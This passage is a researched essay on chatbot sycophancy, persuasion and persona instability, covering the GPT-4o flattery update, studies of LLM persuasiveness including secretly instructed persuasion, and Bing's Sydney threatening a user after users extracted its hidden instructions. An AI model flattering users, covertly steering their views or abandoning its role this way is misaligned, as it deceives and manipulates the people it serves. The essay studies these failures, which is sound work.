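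Raters do reward agreement, at least sometimes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The scoring networks trained on such comparisons also favoured agreement, sometimes rating a well-written false answer that matched the user's belief above a correct one. The researchers also asked chatbots factual questions and then said they didn't think the answer was right. One early version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

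Preference training is only one cause. Perez and colleagues reported in December 2022 that large models repeated users' political opinions back to them even before this stage of training. The models had presumably learned this from text on the web, where people mostly talk to others who agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia worked out that, roughly, preference training strengthens this tendency whenever replies that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than replies that don't. They found that such gaps are common and derived a penalty for agreement that would cancel the effect while changing the model as little as possible.

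Reeves and Nass also studied how computers collect ratings. They had a computer teach 22 people some facts and then announce that it had done a great job. Half then rated the computer on that same machine, and half on another machine across the room. The first group gave it better marks on 20 of 22 adjectives, apparently out of politeness, although all of them used computers daily and later denied being polite to one. Reeves and Nass advised companies to collect opinions on a different computer or on paper, or to ask people to compare two products.

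Preference training mostly follows the last of these suggestions, since raters choose between two replies. This keeps politeness towards a single product from skewing the ratings, but it doesn't prevent flattery from doing so, because raters can still choose the more flattering reply. Thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot's replies are more easily biased, because the user rates one friendly reply inside the product that produced it.

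### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of its extravagant praise. In one, ChatGPT praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, it told someone who had stopped taking their medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

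OpenAI first explained the problem on 29 April, saying that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a more detailed account. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that users' ratings can favour more agreeable replies. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

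This fits the calculation above, with users in place of paid raters. But OpenAI did not publish a test that added or removed only the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change those ratings caused.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model checked for sycophancy. The trials could not have caught the problem either, because they measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and would in future block a release over a fault in behaviour, even if the test and trial results were good.

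Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's written instructions. Simon Willison, the programmer who later examined Grok's instructions, compared the versions. In the old one, OpenAI told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and in the new one, to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old line resembles xAI's instruction to Grok to reflect the tone of a post. It also resembles the behavior people liked best in the Stanford project, where a computer changed its personality to match theirs.

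### Taking the user's side

Flattery is easy to spot when a chatbot calls a silly business plan brilliant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) studies a less obvious case, in which people ask for advice about a quarrel.

The researchers first found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often, on average, than people answering the same questions. (If people endorsed the user in 40 cases out of 100, a model would have done so in about 60.) One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where members describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

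Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In one, about 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

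According to a press account that Ravitch (2026) quotes in *you are awesome*, participants found the sycophantic and the more balanced replies equally neutral. People in the Animal Game enjoyed flattery they knew was flattery, but these participants apparently didn't notice it and took it for an impartial opinion. This makes user ratings a weaker safeguard, because people can't mark down a fault they don't see.

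One objection is that people with a grievance usually ring a friend rather than consult strangers on Reddit, and the friend, who has heard only one side of the story, may well tell them they were right. The forum is also a harsh standard, since its members volunteer to judge people they will never meet. The experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that did not, so they don't show that a sycophantic chatbot gives worse advice than a loyal friend, or that it leaves people worse off than brooding alone.

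This objection weakens the claim that chatbots are making people's relationships worse, but not the finding that sycophantic replies have an effect. There are also reasons to think a chatbot could do more harm than a friend. A friend may know the other person, may remember earlier quarrels, and will probably get tired of the subject, whereas a chatbot will discuss it at any hour for as long as the user likes. Most people also know that a friend is on their side and can allow for that. A better experiment would send people with a real dispute to a chatbot, a friend or nobody, and check a month later whether they had made up. The published experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so the size of any lasting effect is unknown.

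### What newer models do

Developers have since reduced sycophancy on their own tests. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Many users disliked the cooler tone and asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer. Reducing sycophancy may lose a company customers, at least in the short run.

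Sycophancy is harder to fix in long conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic had its newest models take over real conversations in which earlier ones had already been sycophantic or made similar mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, corrected course in only about 10% of them, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributed the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. A user whose chatbot has agreed with them all evening is in this kind of conversation, and conversations that reinforce delusions are an extreme case.

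In spring 2026, Anthropic published a study of sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. The company then wrote practice scenarios based on the situations in which Claude had given in to users, and its next model was sycophantic about half as often in relationship advice.

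Readers can't compare these figures with each other or with those of Cheng and colleagues, because each team used its own prompts and its own definition of sycophancy. Companies are also grading their own products, usually by having another model judge the responses. The figures suggest that deliberate training can reduce sycophancy, and that it is worst on subjects where users have the most at stake and the chatbot has only the user's account.

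### How the early texts score

The first prominent case of this harm in an LLM chatbot was the GPT-4o update, so lead times run to April 2025.

| Text | Harm named? | Cause identified? | Working remedy? | Grade | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance: Microsoft and the World Economic Forum | No | No | No | Missed | None |
| Guidance: Fogg's Principle of Praise (2003) | No, recommended | No | No | Reversed | 22 years |
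| Research: Fogg and Nass (1997) | No | Yes | No | Partly foreseen | 28 years |
| Research warning: Henderson and colleagues (2017) | No | In general terms | No | Partly foreseen | 7 years |
| Research warning: Dinan and colleagues (2021) | Yes | In part | No | Partly foreseen | Almost 4 years |
| Research warning: Cotra (2021) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly foreseen | 3½ years |

None of Microsoft's ten guidelines or the Forum's ten principles covers bots that agree with users too readily. The omission is understandable, because users express few opinions to a bot that takes pizza orders. But a company could have followed all of this advice and still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

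Fogg's principle gets the worst grade, "reversed", because it recommended praise as a means of influence without requiring that users deserve it. Nass's tip about random kindness gets the same grade. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa's rule does not, since it tied praise to what the user had done, but it didn't warn of the danger either. The grade applies to the advice, not its consequences. There is no sign that OpenAI followed a persuasion textbook in April 2025. Its training produced the same technique because people rate flattery highly, as the Animal Game had shown they would.

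That is why the experiment by Fogg and Nass scores better than the principle Fogg later drew from such work. They found the human part of the cause, but they presented it as something for designers to consider, not as a risk, so counting it as a warning is generous. The grade for Henderson and colleagues is also generous, because a remark about badly specified rewards would apply to almost any failure of a trained chatbot.

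Dinan and colleagues clearly described the harm of a system that tells people what they most want to hear, and criticised using engagement to measure quality, but did not connect the two. Their main remedy for the yea-sayer effect was to improve the chatbot's understanding, which turned out not to help much.

The most accurate warning came from outside chatbot research. In September 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published an essay for general readers about why advanced AI might be hard to control. Cotra compared people who train AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra explained that training on human approval could produce such a system, because the training measures only approval. The essay offered no working remedy. It was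 mostly about AI far more powerful than ChatGPT, so someone building a customer-service bot in 2021 would have had little reason to read it.

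## Persuasion by chatbots

A persuasive chatbot moves the user towards an opinion that somebody else may have chosen, whereas a sycophantic one moves towards the user's opinion. Psychologists began to study persuasion by computers in the 1990s, mostly hoping to get people to exercise, recycle or study harder. They expected a computer to persuade people by behaving like a polite and helpful person. LLMs turned out to be very persuasive in experiments, but apparently for a different reason.

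### Fogg's three kinds of intent

B. J. Fogg, who had run the Animal Game with Clifford Nass, called the new field "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as an attempt to change what people do, feel or think. An attempt requires an intention, and Fogg held that machines have none, so a computer can persuade only if it inherits an intention from people. This can happen in three ways:

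- Endogenous intent comes from the designer, as with a video game meant to teach children good health habits.
- Exogenous intent comes from whoever hands the technology to someone else. Fogg's example was a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become more organised.
- Autogenous intent comes from the user, such as someone who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating.

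A developer can train an LLM chatbot to favour a view, a campaign can instruct the same chatbot to win over voters, and a smoker can ask it for help with quitting.

Fogg also thought that computers could persuade as tools, media or social actors. In his example of an office recycling scheme, a computer could calculate how many trees the office had saved, show a picture of a tree that grew with each deposit, or thank people aloud. Chatbots are closest to social actors, which Fogg expected to persuade through social rules and support.

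Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, had already tested one such rule, that people should help those who help them. They gave 76 people two tasks:

1. Each person searched the web with a computer's help. Half got very useful information and half got mediocre information.
2. Each person then compared colours on a screen, supposedly to help the computer build a palette, and could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half used the same computer as before, and half used an identical one.

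People who had received useful information did an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had supplied it, but only 5.9 for a different, identical computer. They also made fewer mistakes. People who had received poor information made more mistakes when they stayed at the same computer, which Fogg and Nass interpreted as retaliation.

The groups had only about 19 people each, and comparing colours is very different from changing one's mind. Fogg and Nass still suggested that designers could use reciprocity to get people to comply, perhaps just by presenting a program's ordinary work as a favour. They left it to later research to determine when this is ethical.

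### Rules for persuaders

A year later, Fogg proposed that designers should at least avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. He also suggested listing who gains and who loses. A more compelling slot machine benefits the casino at the gambler's expense, whereas everyone gains from a program that gets children to eat vegetables. Fogg thought education was the best protection, because people who learn about the tactics can recognise them.

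In 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander published eight principles for persuasive technology. Their golden rule was that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. They also told designers not to misinform people to persuade them, and to disclose their motives and methods unless this would undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The golden rule does not restrain designers who believe in what they are promoting. A campaign worker who admires a candidate would not object to being persuaded to support that candidate, and so could build a bot to persuade everyone else without breaking the rule.

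The 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, makes recommendations on systems that influence emotions, including those that nudge people, or steer their choices without forbidding any. It says people should opt in before a system nudges them, and should be able to recognise a nudge and find out who is behind it.

None of Microsoft's ten guidelines for chatbot builders or the World Economic Forum's ten principles is about persuasion. The closest are Microsoft's call for special care with bots that affect people's health or money, and the Forum's principle of human agency. Microsoft's omission is odd, since the company's own example of a responsible bot was a sales assistant.

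### Persuasion for Good

In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues wanted to build a chatbot that would adapt its appeals to each person's character. To collect examples of human persuasion, they first paired up online workers and asked one in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. This produced 1,017 conversations, and 54% of the people asked to donate did so.

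The researchers labelled each of the persuader's sentences in 300 of the conversations and found ten strategies, including logical and emotional appeals, personal stories, small requests that lead to larger ones, and questions about the other person's life. Only one strategy, giving practical information about how to donate, was clearly associated with more donations, and people who had already decided to give may have asked for that information. Emotional appeals seemed to work better on extroverts, though the researchers warned against making too much of this. Of 236 people who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 gave nothing.

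Wang and colleagues called persuasion "a double-edged sword". They asked builders to start from an intention that benefits the person being persuaded, disclose that the bot is a bot, get consent before using personal data and keep monitoring conversations. They also released their data. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) described a chatbot that used the data and mixed facts with social talk, in the hope that acknowledging the other person would help the appeal.

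The issue of political influence arose shortly before ChatGPT's release. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published in June 2022, warned that search engines and voice assistants could influence people through the answers they give. One of its experiments tested a simulated assistant on 1,138 American voters.

### Debates, elections and expert persuaders

Earlier AI systems were unremarkable persuaders. Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants and found AI and humans about equally able to change attitudes and behaviour, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

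Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates with either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. An odds ratio of 1.81 means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in

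1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 64%

of the comparisons that had a winner. The estimate is imprecise, since the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), studied persuasion in elections rather than on debating topics. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part before national elections. A short chat with a bot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A bot that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

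The largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 LLMs and 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who typically chatted for nine minutes. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

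A team that included some of the same researchers then tested AI against expert human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited world champion debaters and canvassers from a fundraising firm, gave them time to prepare, and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. The team did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

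| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

As part of their coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap, although the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. All of these contests were typed exchanges between strangers, which probably suit an LLM better than a canvasser who is used to talking to people at their doors.

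The effects usually fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. About a third of the shift in the voter experiments remained after more than a month, according to a summary on the media researcher Fabio Giglietto's website. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An exception is a test in which GPT-4 discussed people's own conspiracy theories with them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that belief fell by about 21% and that the effect was still there two months later. A person who has learned why a particular claim is wrong may have less reason to return to their earlier view than someone who has heard one side of a policy debate.

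### Facts, charm and training

The best predictor of an LLM's success in changing opinions is the number of factual claims it makes, whereas the early literature emphasised reciprocity, praise and personality. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to use one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than this basic instruction, as was deep canvassing, a method that relies on sympathetic listening. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

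The contest with the debaters tested this more directly. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants rated this slower version as more humanlike, yet it was less persuasive than the unrestricted one. If social presence were the main cause, the slower version should have been more persuasive.

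The older theory may still be partly right. Every LLM in these experiments was fluent and courteous, so nobody measured how persuasive one would be without those qualities. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies also changed more than the number of facts in them. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage and was still competitive with the human debaters. It relied on logic and facts, while they told more stories and expressed more support and trust.

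Personalisation, which Wang and colleagues hoped to exploit, has added little to chatbots' persuasiveness in later studies. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. In their *Author Correction* (2026), they withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The estimate still favours personalisation, but the difference isn't statistically significant. In the much larger 2025 study, giving models information about the user added only 0.43 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. A profile may add so little because people state their own objections in a conversation, and the model can answer those objections without knowing the person's age or party.

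Training matters more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second network to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. The second network resembles the scoring network in preference training, but it predicts changes of opinion instead of approval. With this method, a small open model that many people could run on their own computers shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, roughly as much as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

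Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers predicted a smaller gain from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive. Fogg's definition doesn't cover such a case, because he counted only intended effects as persuasion. (He gave the example of a rainstorm, which gets people to buy umbrellas without persuading them.)

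The newer version of GPT-4o was also less accurate, especially when instructed to use facts. Fact-checks rated 62% of its claims as accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model asked for many facts may run out of accurate ones. But false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on both this study and the voter experiments: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

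Participants rarely noticed false claims. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Petitions and donations

Fogg advised researchers in 1998 to measure what people do, because behaviour is harder to change than attitudes and can be measured without relying on self-reports. Most studies of persuasion by LLMs have measured opinions instead. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) showed the value of measuring behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked 14,779 British adults to chat with an AI, which in the treatment groups argued for one of eight real petitions. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the AI raised the share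 of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it increased signatures the least of the eight, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, moving from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6, and a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the signatures it gained came mainly from existing supporters.

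So the techniques in the older literature are a better guide to changing what people do than what they think. Wang and colleagues' 2019 list included small requests that lead to larger ones, and practical instructions were the only strategy clearly associated with donations in their data. The differences between strategies were modest, though, and every strategy worked.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also used Save the Children to test how an AI and human canvassers affected donations. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

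### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In the voter study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out. Outside a study, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no reason to discuss tax policy with it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic threat, a company that secretly instructs its assistant to influence users. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions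 by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary). A single open conversation on the subject, held with another group at the end, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot rarely found an opening. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains less than it might seem to. The secret instruction raised the share of people who met any such argument by 51 percentage points, and the average effect is

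share reached × effect on those reached = 0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

Reaching everyone would therefore have only doubled the effect. Most of the gap exists because passing remarks, which had a median length of 54 words on the subject, persuade far less than a whole conversation.

Timing also explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the stealthy remarks were weeks old. Among people whose chatbot had had a chance to make one in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36. Users with the stealthy chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

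This is strong evidence against the fear that a few hidden instructions could swing an election, though Velez and colleagues note that even a small effect might matter in a close one. They also used restrained instructions and didn't test a model trained for persuasion. The result doesn't apply to every use of persuasive AI. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and a campaign's bot can raise the subject itself. Voters can ignore it, but for those who reply, the exchange is much closer to the open conversation.

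Some people also ask chatbots for voting recommendations. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when such requests made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would receive about 10,000 of them.

### Grades for persuasion

In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" with people who had not asked about it, the first prominent case of an LLM chatbot pushing a political claim unprompted. Nobody knows whether it persuaded anyone, so the grades concern chatbots' proven ability to persuade and an attempt to use it more than measured harm to society.

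Microsoft's guidelines and the Forum's framework are rated "missed". Fogg's 1998 paper is rated "partly foreseen", with a lead time of 27 years. Fogg saw that companies could use persuasive computers against their users' interests, but he expected a chatbot's influence to come from its social behaviour. His remedy, education, may help. Orchinik and Rand reported in 2026 that a brief lesson about AI gave people some protection against political persuasion, though the lesson fell well short of preventing most of it.

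Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also get the rating "partly foreseen", with a lead time of 26 years. Their ban on misinformation addresses a fault researchers later measured in the most persuasive models. The ban would protect people from false beliefs but not from influence, since an accurate chatbot can be just as one-sided as an inaccurate one.

The IEEE's recommendations are also rated "partly foreseen", with a lead time of six years. They focused on emotion, which was not the main cause of chatbots' persuasiveness, but an opt-in rule would forbid what the stealthy chatbot did, and outsiders could check compliance by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. The rule protects people less when they willingly start a political conversation, which is where LLMs are most persuasive. *Persuasion for Good*, a research warning, has the same rating and lead time.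 Wang and colleagues named the danger and asked for disclosure and consent, but labelling a message as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive, and the personal data they wanted to protect has added little to LLMs' persuasiveness.

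## Chatbot personas and why they became unstable

Designers of early chatbots gave charm a lot of thought, although facts seem to change people's opinions more. They used the word "persona" for the character a chatbot presents, including its name, tone, traits and stated values. Their manuals explain how to choose a persona and write lines for it, but not what to do if the bot drops it, because a scripted bot can only use the lines written for it.

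### Characters written by copywriters

Salesforce's *Bot Personality*, a page of its design manual, treats a bot as an extension of the company's brand. It lists eleven traits for designers to choose from, including "bold/spunky" and "reserved". Salesforce recommends a celebratory tone when a user finishes a task, an encouraging one when someone is learning a new feature, and a constructive one when something has gone wrong. It also advises against giving the bot a gender, because this can reinforce stereotypes.

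It also warns, "If you don't define your bot's personality, your users will!" In a manual for customer-service bots, this probably meant that people will imagine a personality for a bot that lacks one, though it now looks like a prediction about people who persuade an LLM to adopt a new character.

Microsoft's style guide for bots recommends a brief and empathetic tone for billing problems and a light-hearted one for Xbox. It advises writers to give the bot a specific role and avoid implying that users can ask it anything. Under the heading "Anticipate mischief", it advises them to plan replies for people who swear, talk nonsense or keep repeating a question, and cautions that a joke can backfire if the question was offensive. A writer can do all this quickly if the bot has a limited stock of replies. *Personas Evolved* (Desai, Dubiel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such carefully designed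 personas with the less predictable ones of LLMs.

The best-known criticism of early personas was of the characters companies chose. In May 2019, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published a report on voice assistants called *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title was Siri's reply to users who called it a bitch. Companies had worked out these characters in detail. Google's designers, for example, imagined their assistant as a young woman from Colorado with a history degree, who had won $100,000 on a children's quiz show and liked kayaking.

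UNESCO objected that a female voice that obeys every order and puts up with insults teaches people to expect the same of women. MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study* reported that UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore genderless-sounding voices. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* quotes a UNESCO director on the effects of "hardwired subservience". Assistants' personas were hardwired at the time, in that they stayed the same until their makers changed them. By April 2019, for example, Apple had replaced Siri's reply about blushing with "I don't know how to respond to that".

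### A bot from Los Angeles, Madrid and England

Researchers who trained chatbots on real conversations had already found that the bots didn't stay in one character. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, questioned a bot that had learned from 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It said it lived in Los Angeles, then in Madrid, then in England. It said it was 16 when they asked how old it was, and 18 when they asked its age.

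The bot had learned from thousands of people and gave whichever answer was most probable for each wording of a question, so its answers came from no one person. Li and colleagues therefore gave the network an extra input, a list of numbers *v* for each of 74,003 Twitter users. Instead of p(r | m), the probability of a response *r* to a message *m*, the network now estimated

p(r | m, v)

The network adjusted these numbers during training, and people who wrote alike ended up with similar numbers. If one user with British habits of speech had said that they lived in the UK, the bot could give a similar answer when imitating another such user who had never said where they lived.

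To test the method, the researchers wrote 24 pairs of questions that should get matching answers, such as which country and which city the bot lived in. Excluding ties, judges found the new bot at least somewhat more consistent than the old one in 56.7% of cases, where chance would give 50%. When imitating one user, the new bot still said that it lived in Jakarta and came from England.

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) described the persona in plain sentences instead. Online workers wrote 1,155 short profiles, each with at least five statements, such as that the character had four children or hated Mexican food. Other workers then played these characters in pairs and got to know each other. Their 10,907 conversations became Persona-Chat, a dataset for training chatbots. In the final test, people talked to a bot without knowing it was a bot, rated it from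 1 to 5, and guessed which of two profiles it had been playing.

| Speaker | Consistency | Engagingness | Correct guesses of profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | 4.36 | 4.25 | 95% |
| Bot that picks replies, no profile | 3.36 | 3.88 | 59% |
| Bot that picks replies, with profile | 3.44 | 3.50 | 81% |
| Bot that writes replies, no profile | 2.98 | 3.18 | 51% |
| Bot that writes replies, with profile | 3.14 | 3.13 | 72% |
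| Bot trained on Twitter | 1.95 | 1.75 | 57% |

The profile made the character recognisable but barely improved the consistency ratings. The gains of 0.08 and 0.16 points could easily be due to chance, because each row covers about 100 conversations and the ratings varied widely.

Both teams treated inconsistency as a quality problem. Li and colleagues wanted believable assistants and game characters, and Zhang and colleagues wanted bots that people would enjoy talking to. The raters' example of an inconsistency was a bot that says it has a dog and later says it has no pets. Neither paper discusses the possibility that a bot might change character in a way that frightens or harms someone. A later survey, *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021), still described the goal as a bot that responds from "a fixed persona".

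### Sydney

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft gave the model written instructions to identify itself as Bing Search and not to reveal its internal code name, Sydney. Within days, users got it to reveal both the name and the instructions.

One of them, Marvin von Hagen, later asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It found his post about the instructions through a web search and told him that "my rules are more important than not harming you". In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist for the *New York Times*, that it was in love with him and that he did not love his wife. GeekWire reported that Roose was too unsettled to sleep afterwards. According to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), a user in India had already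 complained on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of 15 February, said trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, and gave two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft thought this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

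Two days later, in another post with the same heading, Microsoft announced limits of 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. After the fifth exchange, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the conversation from the model's input. Many people complained, and on 21 February the company raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft relaxed them further over the following months.

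The limit dealt with the first cause better than the second. The chatbot threatened von Hagen after he asked a simple question, so length can't have been the only cause. Microsoft also admitted in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that internal testing would not typically include such long and intricate sessions, and said it had opened the preview to find unusual uses like these. Peter Lee had defended public testing in much the same way after Tay. Researchers have since built tests for long conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) checks whether 23 models keep the persona of a helpful programming assistant, using real coding sessions, one of them 1,242 turns long.

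### One model, many characters

An LLM's persona can change because of how developers make it:

1. The model first learns to predict text by all sorts of people, including novelists who write dialogue for murderers and robots. To predict what a character will say next, it has to learn how such characters talk.
2. The developer then trains it to reply as one character, a helpful assistant. This makes the assistant much more likely without erasing the others.
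3. In a conversation, the model continues the text in front of it. If the text reads like a scene from a film about a lonely machine, the lonely machine's lines become more probable.
4. If someone trains the model further, its default character may change for every user.

The third step resembles steering a bot like Tay, and the fourth resembles teaching it. A simplified formula for the third step treats the model as a mixture of characters:

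p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(character | conversation) × p(reply | character, conversation)

Suppose the assistant starts out 99 times as likely as the lonely machine, and each of the user's messages is twice as likely to occur in the film as in an ordinary request for help. Each message then doubles the odds of the lonely machine. After six messages the odds are 64 to 99, and after seven they are 128 to 99, so the lonely machine is the more likely character, though no single message was remarkable. The model's own replies are part of the text too, so one odd reply makes the next more likely. The formula shows only how small changes in the odds can add up, because a real network holds no list of characters with probabilities, and real messages are not independent of each other.

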